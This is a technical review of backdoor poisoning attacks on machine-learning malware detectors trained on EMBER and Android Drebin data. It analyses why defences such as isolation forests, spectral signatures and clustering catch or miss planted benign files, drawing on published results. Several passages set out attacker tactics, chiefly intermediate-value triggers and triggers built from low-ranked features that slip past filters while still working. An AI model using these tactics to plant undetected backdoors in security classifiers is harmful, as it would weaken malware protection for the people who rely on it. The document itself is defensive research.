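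The tree also seldom cuts on the trigger's columns. If 5,000 columns vary within the subsample and thirty belong to the trigger, the chance that any of eight cuts uses one of them is about 5%. Most of the other columns are rare features that the planted app doesn't have, so the app stays with the large group at nearly every cut. After eight cuts it may still be among two hundred apps, all with the same ordinary path length. The forest therefore flags apps with many rare features, such as those built with an uncommon toolkit, but misses an app whose only oddity is its combination of common features.

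Extremely rare features can also escape detection. If no app in the subsample has a feature, its column is all zeros and the tree can't split on it, so the feature doesn't affect any app's path through that tree. The forest is most sensitive to features that are common enough to appear in most subsamples but rare enough that a split leaves only a few apps on one side.

### Distances, families and duplicates

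The squared distance between two apps' binary vectors is the number of features that only one of the apps has. An average app in Tian and colleagues' Android data has 41 of the 1,507 features they kept. Suppose two such apps share ten features and so differ in 62. If an attacker adds the same sixteen new features to both, they still differ in 62, because the additions cancel out. Each differs from its own clean version in only sixteen. As with leaf vectors, clustering is therefore more likely to group a poisoned app with other versions of the same app than with other poisoned apps.

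Shared trigger features bring planted apps closer together. In the earlier example, two unrelated apps differ on average in 15 of the 30 permissions, and the trigger removes those differences. But removing 15 differences brings the apps only slightly closer if they also differ in hundreds of other strings.

Android collections contain many groups of samples that are much more alike than the poisoned samples are. *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that 40% of the malware in the original Drebin collection shares its code file with at least one other sample. In one case, 128 samples have the same package name and identical code. Among 3,559 malware samples drawn at random, 57% of the feature vectors were duplicates. The share was still 27% after removing samples with identical code files, since different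 code can produce the same Drebin strings. *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets* (2021) compared the apps' sequences of machine instructions and found that almost half of Drebin's malware consists of exact copies. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) puts the share of repackaged or duplicate apps at about 40% in two newer collections, MalNet-Tiny and CICMalDroid.

The duplicates are also spread unevenly across families. *DAEMON* (2020) counts 24 malware families with at least 20 samples in Drebin, which make up 4,783 of the 5,560 malicious apps. The largest is FakeInstaller, with 925. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 82% of FakeInstaller samples share their code file with another sample, compared with 0.3% in Plankton, a family of 625. A density-based method such as HDBSCAN would probably find FakeInstaller easily and have more trouble with Plankton, for reasons unrelated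 to poison.

All of these figures describe malware, but a filter for clean-label poison searches the benign class. The best evidence on benign apps comes from Liu and colleagues, who counted the test apps that had the same representation as a training app. The share was about 10–40% in one collection and 10–30% in another. In a third, of Google Play apps, it was often more than half, counting apps that matched either in their feature vector or in a numerical summary of their code structure. Only 6% of that collection was malicious, so most of the matches must have been benign. Liu and colleagues attribute the matches to frequent version updates, shared components, cloning, regional releases and online tools that build apps without programming. Their vectors had 1,159 to 16,978 columns, far fewer than the original Drebin's, which makes exact matches more likely.

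*Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) treats apps as variants of one another if the distance between their vectors falls below a small threshold. A poison filter that deletes dense groups would find similar apps in much the same way, and might delete every clean app made with a particular app builder.

A vendor might not notice the duplicates from its detector's accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a Drebin-style SVM had an F1 score on malware of 96.8% with duplicates in the data and 95.7% without identical code files. Duplicates affected clustering much more. Removing duplicate vectors before filtering takes little compute and would eliminate the groups at distance zero, but near-duplicates and shared libraries would remain.

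### The original Drebin test

In 2020, Severi and colleagues tested a backdoor on the original Drebin dataset. Its blended trigger had thirty features, all hardware components or permissions that an app declares. The attack only added features, so that the apps kept working. The detector was a linear SVM, the same type of model Drebin uses, trained on all 545,000 columns.

With 2% of the training set poisoned, the SVM detected an average of 42.9% of the triggered malware it would otherwise have caught, an attack success rate of about 57%. Its false-positive rate changed by less than 0.08 percentage points. Because Drebin is 96% benign, the poisoned share of the benign class was also about 2%, as in the permissions example.

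A linear SVM can learn this backdoor because it adds up feature weights, so thirty common features can have a large combined effect even if each matters little alone. An isolation forest splits on one column at a time and doesn't compute such a sum.

When Severi and colleagues ran an isolation forest on the original Drebin features, it found none of the poisoned apps. On the full EMBER features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files. They don't report how many clean apps it removed from Drebin, so its lift over random removal is unknown. But a 2% poisoning rate implies roughly 2,500 poisoned apps, so even a random filter that discarded 0.5% of the class would have caught about a dozen. Either the forest flagged almost nothing or it scored the poisoned apps as more ordinary than the clean ones, and both outcomes fit the way it splits binary columns.

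The same test on PDF files gave a poison recall of 12.5%. Those files have only 135 features, so a thirty-feature trigger takes up more than a fifth of them, compared with less than one in ten thousand in Drebin. This suggests that the number of irrelevant features matters, although PDF features also include counts and sizes, which can take unusual values.

### Eight defences against a handful of poisoned samples

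Tian and colleagues tested a harder case in 2023, with much less poison. Their Android dataset, which they call DREBIN-2017, contains apps from 2017 to 2020 rather than the original Drebin collection. They reduced the Drebin features to the 1,507 most useful for classification. They poisoned 100 of the 120,000 benign apps in the training set and, on EMBER, 30 of 300,000 benign files. Each trigger consisted of sixteen features with rare values, and they placed it in benign programs that, according to a model, differed from most of the benign class. The detectors were neural networks with four hidden layers.

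Before any defence, the networks detected almost none of the triggered malware. The table shows results for six of the defences. "Detected" is the share of triggered malware the network caught after the defence, and "accuracy" is its accuracy on clean data.

| Defence | What it does | EMBER: detected | EMBER: accuracy | Android: detected | Android: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.02% | 99.3% | 0.05% | 98.3% |
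| Isolation forest | Removes suspicious samples | 0.02% | 99.3% | 0.05% | 98.3% |
| Activation clustering | Removes suspicious samples | 0.01% | 98.9% | 0.04% | 98.3% |
| Autoencoder | Replaces each sample with a compressed and rebuilt copy | 2.2% | 98.0% | 44.6% | 96.7% |
| DP-SGD | Limits each sample's influence on training and adds noise | 96–100% | 86% | 94–97% | 91–92% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Removes network units that react strongly to small changes in their weights | 0.02% | 99.1% | 0.8% | 97.9% |
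| Adversarial training | Also trains on samples altered to cause errors | 0.01% | 98.7% | 0.05% | 97.9% |

The other two defences don't filter samples either. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. It produced a 37-feature trigger for EMBER and a 4-feature one for Android, and neither contained any correct features. MNTD, which judges whole models, scored 0.84 on EMBER and 0.53 on Android, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of features an attacker could plausibly change, 35 in EMBER but more than 900 in their Android data. MNTD learns from example backdoors, and with so many possible features, its examples probably looked nothing like the real one.

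On the Android data, the isolation forest removed 500 clean apps and none of the 100 poisoned ones. As in the EMBER test, removing that many at random would have caught fewer than one poisoned sample, so this is weak evidence. Activation clustering removed six clean apps and no poisoned ones. As in the botnet traffic tests, a few extreme samples had formed their own cluster. On EMBER, activation clustering removed 39,343 clean files and two of the 30 poisoned ones, according to the paper's table (the text reports none). Removing as many files at random would have caught about four.

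Group-based filters have very little signal to detect when the poison is this small a share of the data. A hundred apps are 0.08% of the benign class. Their centre would have to lie about 35 standard deviations from the clean one to set the top direction in spectral signatures, and 30 poisoned files in EMBER would need a distance of 100. The rough condition for 2-means gives distances of 28 and 80. If a defender ran spectral signatures on the raw Android columns, sixteen trigger features could add a variance of at most 0.013, about a nineteenth of what one common permission contributes. HDBSCAN would also fail if the defender kept the settings that Severi and colleagues used on EMBER, which set the minimum cluster size at 3,000 files.

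An isolation forest doesn't need poisoned samples to form a group, and the 100 planted apps are too few to mask one another. But about four out of five subsamples of 256 apps would contain none of them. If the trigger's features are so rare that the clean apps in those subsamples also lack them, most trees can't split on those features.

A filter must also catch nearly all of the poison to stop such attacks. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, ten planted apps with a sixteen-feature trigger were enough to make the Android network miss more than 95% of the triggered malware, and a single planted file was enough for the EMBER network. A filter that catches 90% of the poison could therefore still leave a working backdoor. Boosted trees may be less vulnerable, because Tian and colleagues found their attack relatively ineffective when they transferred it to LightGBM.

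DP-SGD succeeded where the filters failed because it doesn't have to find the poison. It limits every sample's effect on the weights, which weakens a backdoor that depends on a few samples having a large effect. Learning to classify rare but harmless programs also depends on a few samples having a large effect, so the limit probably explains part of the accuracy loss. A commercial detector with 86% accuracy on EMBER would be useless.

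Neither Android test included spectral signatures, and no replication of either test seems to have been published, so the case against that filter on binary vectors is based on arithmetic. Researchers have since proposed filters that use other signals. For example, Utomo and colleagues mention nested training and disagreement among an ensemble of models.

### Removing the rare features

Subspace compression, which merges thinly populated ranges of values on EMBER, is much simpler on binary data. A column with two values has no ranges to merge, so Tian and colleagues dropped every feature that fewer than 1% of the training apps had. This left 968 of the 1,507 features. Accuracy on clean apps barely fell, from 98.3% to 98.2%, and the false-positive rate rose from 2.28% to 2.45%. With a threshold of 16%, which left just 78 features, accuracy was still 97.4%.

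The threshold also blocks strings that the attacker has invented. The full Drebin format allows these strings because the detector gives every string its own column, and only planted apps will contain the invented ones. In Tian and colleagues' tests, ordinary feature selection removed some invented strings but kept others. With a 1% threshold, such a string would survive only if the attacker planted more than 2,000 apps.

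An attacker can still build a trigger from the features that remain. With 300 planted apps and a trigger made from sixteen of the rarest remaining features, the network detected only 4.3% of the triggered malware. In the compressed EMBER test, which used 2,000 planted files, the detection rate was 41%. The next table shows the defences after compression.

| Defence | EMBER: detected | EMBER: accuracy | Android: detected | Android: accuracy |
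|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 99.2% | 4.3% | 98.2% |
| Isolation forest | 95.5% | 88.1% | 14.3% | 97.7% |
| Activation clustering | 53.6% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Autoencoder | 90.1% | 97.7% | 75.6% | 97.2% |
| DP-SGD | 97–100% | 81–82% | 93–96% | 92% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 56.6% | 98.9% | 2.6% | 96.7% |
| Neural Cleanse, then further training | 97.4% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 98.0% |

(The dashes replace figures that the paper seems to have copied from the test without compression. For the autoencoder on EMBER, its text gives 95.1% instead of 90.1%.)

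Neural Cleanse improved the most, reconstructing six of the sixteen trigger features on EMBER and five on Android, along with a few wrong ones. Tian and colleagues then added the reconstructed features to known malware and trained the network further so that it would ignore them. This required 60,000 samples known to be clean on EMBER and 20,000 on Android. It also repairs only the network and removes nothing from the training set, so a vendor that uses boosted trees would still have the poison in its data.

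On the compressed Android data, the isolation forest removed poisoned apps at a higher rate than clean ones. It removed 53 of the 300 poisoned apps (18%) and 5,271 clean ones (4.4%), a lift of about 4, compared with only about 1.4 on the compressed EMBER data. The way the forest cuts binary columns may explain this. Every remaining feature occurs in at least 1% of the training apps, so most subsamples probably contain it and the trees can cut on it. A planted app has sixteen of the rarest features at once, and a cut on any of them leaves it in a small group. The 1% threshold also removed many of the rare feature names that had made harmless apps look unusual.

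That still left 247 poisoned apps in the training set, and the retrained network missed 86% of the triggered malware. Activation clustering caught slightly more poison, 63 apps, but it also removed 56,055 clean apps, or 47% of the benign class. Its lift was 0.45, so the remaining apps contained a higher share of poison than before.

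## What changes when filtering uses only the features that matter most to the model?

Most columns in an EMBER or Drebin row have nothing to do with the trigger, and they cause much of the trouble described so far. Their natural variation outranks the poison in spectral signatures, they keep poisoned files apart in a clustering, and an isolation forest makes uninformative cuts on them. A vendor can't delete the irrelevant columns because it doesn't know the trigger, but it can guess where the trigger is likely to be. The attacker needs the planted files to change the model's predictions, which is easiest with features that already influence those predictions strongly. So the vendor can rank the features by attribution, keep the top few dozen, and run the filter on those alone. The detector still trains on every column of the files that remain.

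### How much dilution the selection removes

With the usual depth limit, an isolation tree makes at most eight random cuts on the way to any file. If 17 of 2,351 columns carry the trigger, the chance that a path of eight cuts uses at least one of them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{17}{2351}\right)^8 \approx 0.06$$

In about 94 trees out of 100, then, the trigger has no effect on where a poisoned file ends up. Now suppose the vendor keeps 32 columns, and 8 of them belong to the trigger:

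$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{8}{32}\right)^8 \approx 0.90$$

The effect on the anomaly score can also be estimated. With 8 trigger columns out of 32, a tree first cuts on a trigger column at its fourth cut, on average. Suppose the trigger's values are so rare that this cut separates the poisoned files from nearly all the clean ones. At a 2% poison share, the subsample contains about five poisoned files, and separating them from one another takes about 2.6 more cuts. The path is then about 6.6 cuts long, which gives a score of 0.64, compared with 0.5 for a path of average length. The true path is probably a little shorter, because earlier cuts would already have split up some of the five. On the full row, the first cut on a trigger column would come at about the 138th cut, on average, but the tree stops at the eighth.

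Using only these features also helps clustering. Over 32 standardised columns, the squared distance between two unrelated clean files averages 64. For two poisoned files that agree on 8 of those columns, it averages 48, a quarter less. On the full row, the reduction was 0.7%.

Spectral signatures gains less. If the trigger shifts each of its 8 remaining columns by one standard deviation, the poison adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 8, or about 0.16, to the variance along its direction. That is half of what it added on the full row, because the selection discarded 9 trigger columns along with the irrelevant ones. But the selection also removes most of the variance unrelated to the trigger, so extreme trigger values could now account for up to a quarter of the total variance instead of 0.7%. The moderate shift in this example could still be missed, because two influential columns with a correlation above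 about 0.16 would create a direction with more variance.

### The EMBER experiment

In 2020, Severi and colleagues tried filtering with only the features that mattered most to the model. They used the first edition of EMBER, with 6,000 poisoned files in a training set of 600,000, and limited the triggers to 17 features that their tool could alter in real programs. The detectors were LightGBM and EmberNN, their four-layer neural network.

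Three triggers were planted in each detector's training data. The first used values that seldom occur in the data. The second used more common values in a combination that clean files don't contain, so it is also a rare-value trigger by the definition used here. The third was a blended trigger. The three are labeled "rare values", "rare combination" and "blended" in the tables below.

To choose the columns for the filters, the researchers trained a clean model on 120,000 trusted files, computed SHAP values for those files, and kept the 32 most important features. They then ran three filters on the benign class:

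- Spectral signatures removed the 15% of files with the highest scores. This is 7.5 times the number of planted files, a far more generous budget than the 1.5 times that Tran and colleagues recommend.
- HDBSCAN took the place of 2-means, because the researchers expected the planted files to form a dense group. They set the minimum cluster size at 3,000 files and the minimum for a dense region at 600. (The paper gives 600 as 0.5%, but it is 0.2% of 300,000.) They computed silhouette scores for the clusters and removed files from each cluster with a probability that depended on its score.
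- The isolation forest ran with default settings. The number of files it removed varied between runs, so it apparently used a fixed cut-off score and not a fixed budget.

In the tables, "before" and "after" are the shares of triggered malware that the detector caught before filtering and after retraining on the filtered data. Both shares include only malware that the detector recognised without the trigger. The false-removal rates are based on the paper's count of removed benign files, as reported, and an assumed total of 294,000 clean files in the class.

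**LightGBM**

| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Poison recall | Benign files removed | False-removal rate | Lift | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | Spectral signatures | 962 | 16.0% | 45,000 | 15.3% | 1.05 | 59.4% | 71.2% |
| Rare values | HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 63.8% | 102,251 | 34.8% | 1.8 | 59.4% | 74.2% |
| Rare values | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 100% | 11,184 | 3.8% | 26 | 59.4% | 99.2% |
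| Rare combination | Spectral signatures | 961 | 16.0% | 44,999 | 15.3% | 1.05 | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| Rare combination | HDBSCAN | 3,372 | 56.2% | 93,430 | 31.8% | 1.8 | 55.8% | 70.6% |
| Rare combination | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 100% | 11,480 | 3.9% | 26 | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| Blended | Spectral signatures | 328 | 5.5% | 45,000 | 15.3% | 0.36 | 83.2% | 79.3% |
| Blended | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 26.8% | 115,282 | 39.2% | 0.68 | 83.2% | 84.3% |
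| Blended | Isolation forest | 204 | 3.4% | 8,927 | 3.0% | 1.1 | 83.2% | 83.7% |

**EmberNN**

| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Poison recall | Benign files removed | False-removal rate | Lift | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | Spectral signatures | 906 | 15.1% | 45,000 | 15.3% | 0.99 | 41.0% | 64.1% |
| Rare values | HDBSCAN | 3,075 | 51.3% | 137,597 | 46.8% | 1.1 | 41.0% | 35.1% |
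| Rare values | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 100% | 14,512 | 4.9% | 20 | 41.0% | 99.99% |
| Rare combination | Spectral signatures | 906 | 15.1% | 45,000 | 15.3% | 0.99 | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| Rare combination | HDBSCAN | 2,499 | 41.7% | 125,460 | 42.7% | 0.98 | 83.4% | 58.5% |
| Rare combination | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 100% | 15,362 | 5.2% | 19 | 83.4% | 99.99% |
| Blended | Spectral signatures | 904 | 15.1% | 45,000 | 15.3% | 0.98 | 84.6% | 96.9% |
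| Blended | HDBSCAN | 1,610 | 26.8% | 120,401 | 41.0% | 0.66 | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| Blended | Isolation forest | 175 | 2.9% | 13,289 | 4.5% | 0.65 | 84.6% | 80.3% |

### Does the count of benign files include the poison?

The paper's "goodware removed" column most likely counts every removed file with a benign label, including the files counted under "poisons removed", although its name suggests only clean files. Anderson and Roth's training set has 300,000 benign files, and the spectral filter removes a fixed 15% of them, or 45,000. The goodware column shows 45,000 in five of the six spectral runs and 44,999 in the sixth, whether the filter removed 328 poisoned files or 962. If the column excluded poisoned files, the filter would have removed 45,328 files in one run and 45,962 in another, which a fixed 15% cut can't do.

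The isolation forest's counts are weaker evidence for the same reading. Rare trigger values stretch a column's range, so more of the random cuts fall in the gap between poisoned and clean files. Those cuts lengthen the clean files' paths, so the forest should remove fewer clean files than it does with a blended trigger. The counts match this prediction when poisoned files are excluded. On LightGBM, the forest removed 5,184 and 5,480 clean files with the rare-value triggers and 8,723 with the blended one. On EmberNN, it removed 8,512 and 9,362 with the rare-value triggers and 13,114 with the blended one. When poisoned files are included, the order reverses for both detectors.

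The correction barely changes the rates for spectral signatures and HDBSCAN. But the forest's false-removal rate against rare-value triggers falls from 3.8–5.2% to 1.8–3.2%, and its lift rises from 19–26 to 31–57. The tables therefore probably understate the forest's best results. The code is public under the GitHub account ClonedOne, so other researchers could check this by rerunning the experiment and counting the two kinds of file separately.

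The figure of 45,000 also implies that the filter searched the entire benign half of the training set. If it had left out the trusted files, and half of those were benign, 15% of the remaining benign files would have been 36,000.

### Why the isolation forest succeeded, and on what

On the full set of EMBER features, the isolation forest caught 60 to 70 of the 6,000 planted files. On the 32 selected features, it caught all 6,000 in each of the four runs with a rare-value trigger, and the retrained detectors then recognised at least 99.2% of the triggered malware. No planted files remained, so the 0.8% that LightGBM missed must have another cause. A clean model may treat some of the trigger's values as signs of benign software.

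Files that resemble one another are harder for the forest to isolate. This contradicts the suggestion by Severi and colleagues that the forest might single out the planted files because they are alike while ordinary benign files are very diverse. The planted files in the blended runs also had identical values in the trigger's columns, yet the forest removed them at about the same rate as clean files on LightGBM and at a lower rate on EmberNN. The forest must therefore have isolated the other planted files because their values, or combinations of values, were rare.

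Severi's 2024 dissertation, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, repeats these findings. He takes the failure on the full feature set as support for Tran and colleagues' observation that clean and poisoned samples aren't separable enough in the original features. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 32 selected columns are original features too. The researchers call them a proxy for a latent representation, but they used the model only to rank the features, and nothing amplified the values. For rare-value triggers, clean and poisoned samples were already separable in the original features, but the other 2,319 columns obscured the difference.

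Selecting features didn't help against the blended trigger. The forest left about 97% of the poison in place, and detection of triggered malware rose from 83.2% to 83.7% on LightGBM but fell from 84.6% to 80.3% on EmberNN. Removing irrelevant columns can't make a file look unusual if many clean files have the same values in the relevant ones.

In the blended runs, the forest treated the planted files much like clean ones, so it would probably remove a similar 3–4.5% of an unpoisoned benign class. Severi and colleagues don't describe the removed files, and their results for the defences don't include a false-positive rate after retraining. Removing these files could harm the detector more than their share suggests, because they have unusual values in the features on which it relies most, and it may need them to learn which unusual values are harmless.

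### Why spectral signatures stayed near chance

Removing 15% of the benign class at random would catch about 900 of the 6,000 planted files. Spectral signatures caught between 904 and 962 in five runs and 328 in the sixth.

The counts are also oddly similar across triggers. On LightGBM, the filter caught 962 files with one rare-value trigger and 961 with the other. On EmberNN, it caught 906, 906 and 904 files with three different triggers. If it had removed files independently at random each time, the counts would typically have differed from their average by about 28. A likely explanation is that the researchers planted each trigger in the same benign files and that the top direction had almost nothing to do with the trigger. The filter would then have ranked those files by their other features and removed nearly the same ones every time.

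The blended trigger on LightGBM is the exception. Its values must have affected the scores, but they moved the planted files towards the middle of the benign class, where the filter removes the fewest files. The poisoned share of the class rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, and the retrained detector caught slightly less of the triggered malware than before.

Scaling may have contributed to the poor spectral results. According to one version of the paper, the researchers standardised all values to the range from −1 to 1 before selecting the 32 features, but Severi's dissertation omits this step from its account of the same experiment. If they did scale the data, that rules out the partial explanation suggested above, that the data weren't scaled at all. Even then, the columns could have had different variances, because fitting each one into a fixed range doesn't equalise variance.

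In an invented example, most files have values near 100 in one column, the trigger has a value of 5,000, and one clean file has a value of a million. After scaling to the range from −1 to 1, the trigger is only 0.01 away from the ordinary files. If 2% of the files are poisoned, the trigger adds about two millionths to the column's variance. A yes/no flag set in half of the files is scaled to −1s and 1s, so its variance is 1. The top direction would therefore follow columns like the flag, even if only the poisoned files had the trigger's value.

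The isolation forest doesn't have this problem, because rescaling doesn't affect it and its small subsamples will almost never include the one huge file. This could explain why the forest found every planted file in columns where spectral signatures found no more than chance would. In the 2026 repetition by Utomo and colleagues, spectral signatures did find rare-value triggers among 32 standardised features. That result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it, because the two studies also differ in other ways.

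### HDBSCAN and the noise in retraining

HDBSCAN did a little better than chance on LightGBM's rare-value triggers, with a lift of 1.8, and about as well as chance on EmberNN's. It did worse than chance on the blended triggers. Even in its best results, it removed between 93,430 and 137,597 files, or roughly a third to a half of the benign class.

Part of the reason is that the filter removed members of a cluster with a probability below 1. Even if all the planted files had formed one cluster, some would have stayed in the data, and the filter removed files from clean clusters in the same way. Another reason, which Severi describes in his dissertation, is that the dense regions an attack creates are difficult to tell from those that occur naturally among benign programs. Many versions of one popular installer, for example, would also form a tight group.

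The detection rates after HDBSCAN are hard to interpret, particularly for the neural network. With the rare-value trigger, HDBSCAN removed more than half of the planted files, but detection of triggered malware fell from 41% to 35%. With the rare combination, it removed about 42% of the planted files, and detection fell from 83% to 59%. The loss of so many benign files probably didn't cause these drops, because it should make a network more likely to classify a file as malware.

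Spectral signatures had the opposite result. The method removed about as many planted files as random deletion would, yet EmberNN's detection rose from 41% to 64% on the rare-value trigger and by 12 percentage points on the blended one. Finding poison can't explain these gains, so they are weak evidence that the filter works. Differences between training runs may explain much of them, since the paper's table of defences gives one figure for each case and no measure of spread. The isolation forest's results on the rare-value triggers are more reliable, because the filter removed all the poison and both detectors recovered almost completely.

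### Who ranks the features

In the experiment, the feature ranking came from a clean model. Severi and colleagues assume that the defender has a small set of trusted, labelled files, which they consider realistic because security companies often have internal data. Their set held 120,000 files, which is not small for a vendor that has to pay experts to check each one.

A fifth of the data does seem to be enough for a useful ranking. In the same paper's attack experiments, the researchers designed a 16-feature trigger using a LightGBM model trained on only 20% of the training data, then planted it in the full set. The result differed by about 4 percentage points from that of a trigger designed with all the data. If an attacker can identify the important features from a fifth of the data, a defender probably can too.

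A vendor with that much trusted data could also try the simpler approach of training a clean model and checking whether it classifies benign-labelled files as malicious. Severi and colleagues considered using a drop in the clean model's accuracy as a warning sign, but found that it couldn't distinguish planted files from legitimate ones, especially with stealthier triggers. When they planted blended triggers in benign files, EmberNN's accuracy on those files changed by only about 0.3 percentage points on average.

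Without trusted files, the vendor has to compute attributions on a model that may already contain the backdoor. A poisoned model relies on the trigger, but ranking features by average attribution gives that reliance little weight because the trigger appears in only 2% of the benign class. Suppose a trigger feature contributes 1 to the score of each planted file, ignoring the sign, and 0.02 to the score of every other benign file. Its average is about 0.04, so an ordinary feature that contributes 0.3 to every file would rank far above it. The trigger's features will therefore rank near the top mainly if they were already influential before the attack.

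An attacker might also try to distort the ranking. Severi and colleagues cite earlier work by Xiao and colleagues, who found that small amounts of poisoned data can mislead several feature-selection methods, including LASSO, a linear method that discards features by setting their weights to zero. Those methods differ from a SHAP ranking, and the EMBER experiment didn't include such an attack.

### How many features to keep

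Severi and colleagues fixed the number of features at 32 and reported no results for any other number. Utomo and colleagues also used 32. Neither paper reports how many of the trigger's features were among the 32, so the 8 in the calculation above is an assumption.

A short list may leave out most of the trigger, while a long one brings back the dilution. The table shows this tradeoff for a hypothetical 17-feature trigger whose features are fairly influential but not all at the top of the ranking.

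| Features kept | Trigger features among them | Chance that eight cuts meet at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 32 | 8 | 90% |
| 100 | 12 | 64% |
| 500 | 16 | 23% |
| 2,351 | 17 | 6% |

In this example, keeping 10 features or 32 makes little difference, and a vendor could keep 100 and still have a far better chance of catching the poisoned files than with the full row. With a different trigger, though, the top 10 might include none of the trigger's features. Running the forest on feature lists of several lengths would guard against that, but each run would also remove some clean files.

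The filter is less likely to encounter a small trigger, even when the list contains all of the trigger's features. The chance of encountering it is 66% with 4 trigger features among 32, and 22% with 1. Using so few features weakens the attack, but it can still succeed. When Severi and colleagues could choose any features, four trigger features and 6,000 planted files still gave an attack success rate of about 60% against LightGBM.

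### When the attacker avoids the influential features

If none of the trigger's features are in the selected subspace, a planted file is identical in that subspace to the benign program that carries it. The filter then removes planted files at the same rate as similar clean ones, whatever the trigger's values. An attacker who expects this defence could build the trigger from lower-ranked features.

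The attack should then weaken, and the EMBER results give a rough idea of how much. On LightGBM, attacks using eight features chosen from the whole row succeeded more than 97% of the time. With the same number of planted files, triggers confined to the 17 alterable features succeeded roughly 17% to 55% of the time, depending on the selection method. But when Severi and colleagues doubled the poison to 2% of the training set, the 17-feature attack did about as well as the unrestricted one had at 1%. An attacker who can upload enough files may therefore be able to make up for weaker features. The comparison is imperfect because some of the 17 features were probably influential, and the researchers didn't design a trigger to avoid the filter's list.

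A vendor could instead choose columns by how easily an attacker can alter them. In the first edition of EMBER, 2,316 of the 2,351 columns come from hashing, and Severi and colleagues considered these extremely difficult to set to a chosen value. That leaves 35 columns, including all 17 that their triggers used. Eight random cuts among those 35 would fall on at least one trigger column more than 99% of the time, and the vendor could list these columns without attributions or trusted files. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it has an obvious gap, because attackers who write their own benign programs, as Severi and colleagues mention advanced attackers might, have more control over what those programs contain.

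The same shortcut would be less useful on Android, where Tian and colleagues counted more than 900 features that an attacker could plausibly change. Ranking features by attribution might still help there, but the isolation forest failed on Drebin when run on the original features, and the paper reports no run on a selected subspace.

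## Which poisoned samples stay hidden among the selected features?

In the 2020 experiments, the isolation forest ran on 32 selected features and caught every file with a rare-value trigger but very few with a blended one. Those experiments used only three triggers, which left much of the range between rare and blended untested. Utomo and colleagues covered more of that range in 2026 by comparing eight types of values, from rare to blended, for the same trigger features.

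### Eight types of trigger on two datasets

The researchers trained LightGBM on 120,000 files from EMBER 2018 and on 208,000 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024. Half of each set was benign. They poisoned 1% of the data, using triggers that covered 17 features in the first dataset and 19 in the second. They put each trigger either into randomly chosen benign files or into benign files that resemble malware. They then ran the filters on 32 standardised features, with the isolation forest set to remove 2% of the files.

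The table sorts the eight types into four pairs by how common their values are. Each cell gives the range of the pair's means, and the recall columns cover both kinds of host file.

| Trigger values | Forest recall, 2018 | Forest recall, 2024 | Attack success, 2018, random hosts | 2018, malware-like hosts | 2024, random hosts | 2024, malware-like hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 99.7–100% | 100% | 70–78% | 98–99% | 15–16% | 99% |
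| Fairly rare | 89–99% | 79–99% | 61–75% | 89–95% | 15–17% | 93–96% |
| Intermediate | 1–26% | 3–29% | 29–46% | 79–94% | 10–11% | 93–99% |
| Blended | 0–0.1% | 0–2.6% | 6–47% | 43–87% | 3–7% | 67–72% |

The paper's descriptions of the values are enough to determine the first and last rows. But it doesn't count the clean files that match each trigger, so the split between the two middle rows relies on the forest's own results. Only the first and last rows are therefore good evidence that recall varies with rarity.

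Those two rows agree with the 2020 results, though they come from two newer datasets and use a different cut-off for the forest. The two studies aren't fully independent, because the later one tested the earlier trigger designs as well as its own.

Intermediate triggers are the worst case for a defender. One type had an attack success rate of 94% on EMBER 2018 with a poison recall of 6%, and 93% on EMBER2024 with a recall of 29%. The other reached 99% on EMBER2024 with a recall of 10%. All three results come from malware-like hosts. An attacker who gives up the rarest values can therefore lose almost no effectiveness while keeping most of the poisoned files in the training set.

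Blended triggers were the best hidden, but their success rates varied widely with the dataset and the host files, from 7% to 87% for one type and from 3% to 67% for the other. Accuracy on clean files did not distinguish strong attacks from weak ones, since it stayed between 97.6% and 98.0% on EMBER 2018 and between 98.5% and 98.9% on EMBER2024.

### Learnable without being rare

An anomaly score measures how unusual a file is, not how much training on it changes the model. The rare-value triggers on EMBER2024 show this difference most clearly. They succeeded about 15% of the time in random hosts and 99% in malware-like hosts, but the forest caught 100% of the planted files in both cases because the trigger values were equally rare.

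The forest ignores labels, whereas boosted trees learn from how many benign and malicious files have the trigger's values.

Take three imaginary triggers, each planted in 1,200 benign files. The first also occurs naturally in 10 clean benign files and 10 pieces of malware, the second in 100 of each, and the third in 1,000 of each. Before the attack, half of the files with any of these triggers are malware. The next table shows what the planted files do to that share, and to the score that a model would give if it judged files by the trigger alone. (A score of 0 means 50% malware, as before.)

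| Natural carriers in each class | Malware share after poisoning | Score after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | −4.8 |
| 100 | 7% | −2.6 |
| 1,000 | 31% | −0.8 |

If the model added these scores to the evidence from the rest of the file, malware that would otherwise score 2 would pass as benign with either of the first two triggers, but not with the third. Files that naturally contain the trigger therefore weaken what the model learns from the poisoned samples, but it takes many of them to cancel it.

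The second trigger's combination of values is rare, appearing in only 100 clean benign files, but the forest may still miss it. If each value is common on its own, single-column cuts isolate the planted files poorly, as with common permissions in Drebin. This is probably how the intermediate triggers could be both effective and hard to isolate, although the paper doesn't measure where their values lie.

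Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give this distinction a general form. They treat a trigger as one more feature of the data. The *support* of a feature is the set of training examples that have it. Its *strength* is the expected change in the model's output, on examples with the feature, when the training set contains one more such example:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

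Here *g*(*k*) is the average output on those examples when exactly *k* training examples have the feature. A backdoor works if *g* is much higher with all the planted examples than with none, whether or not the feature looks strange.

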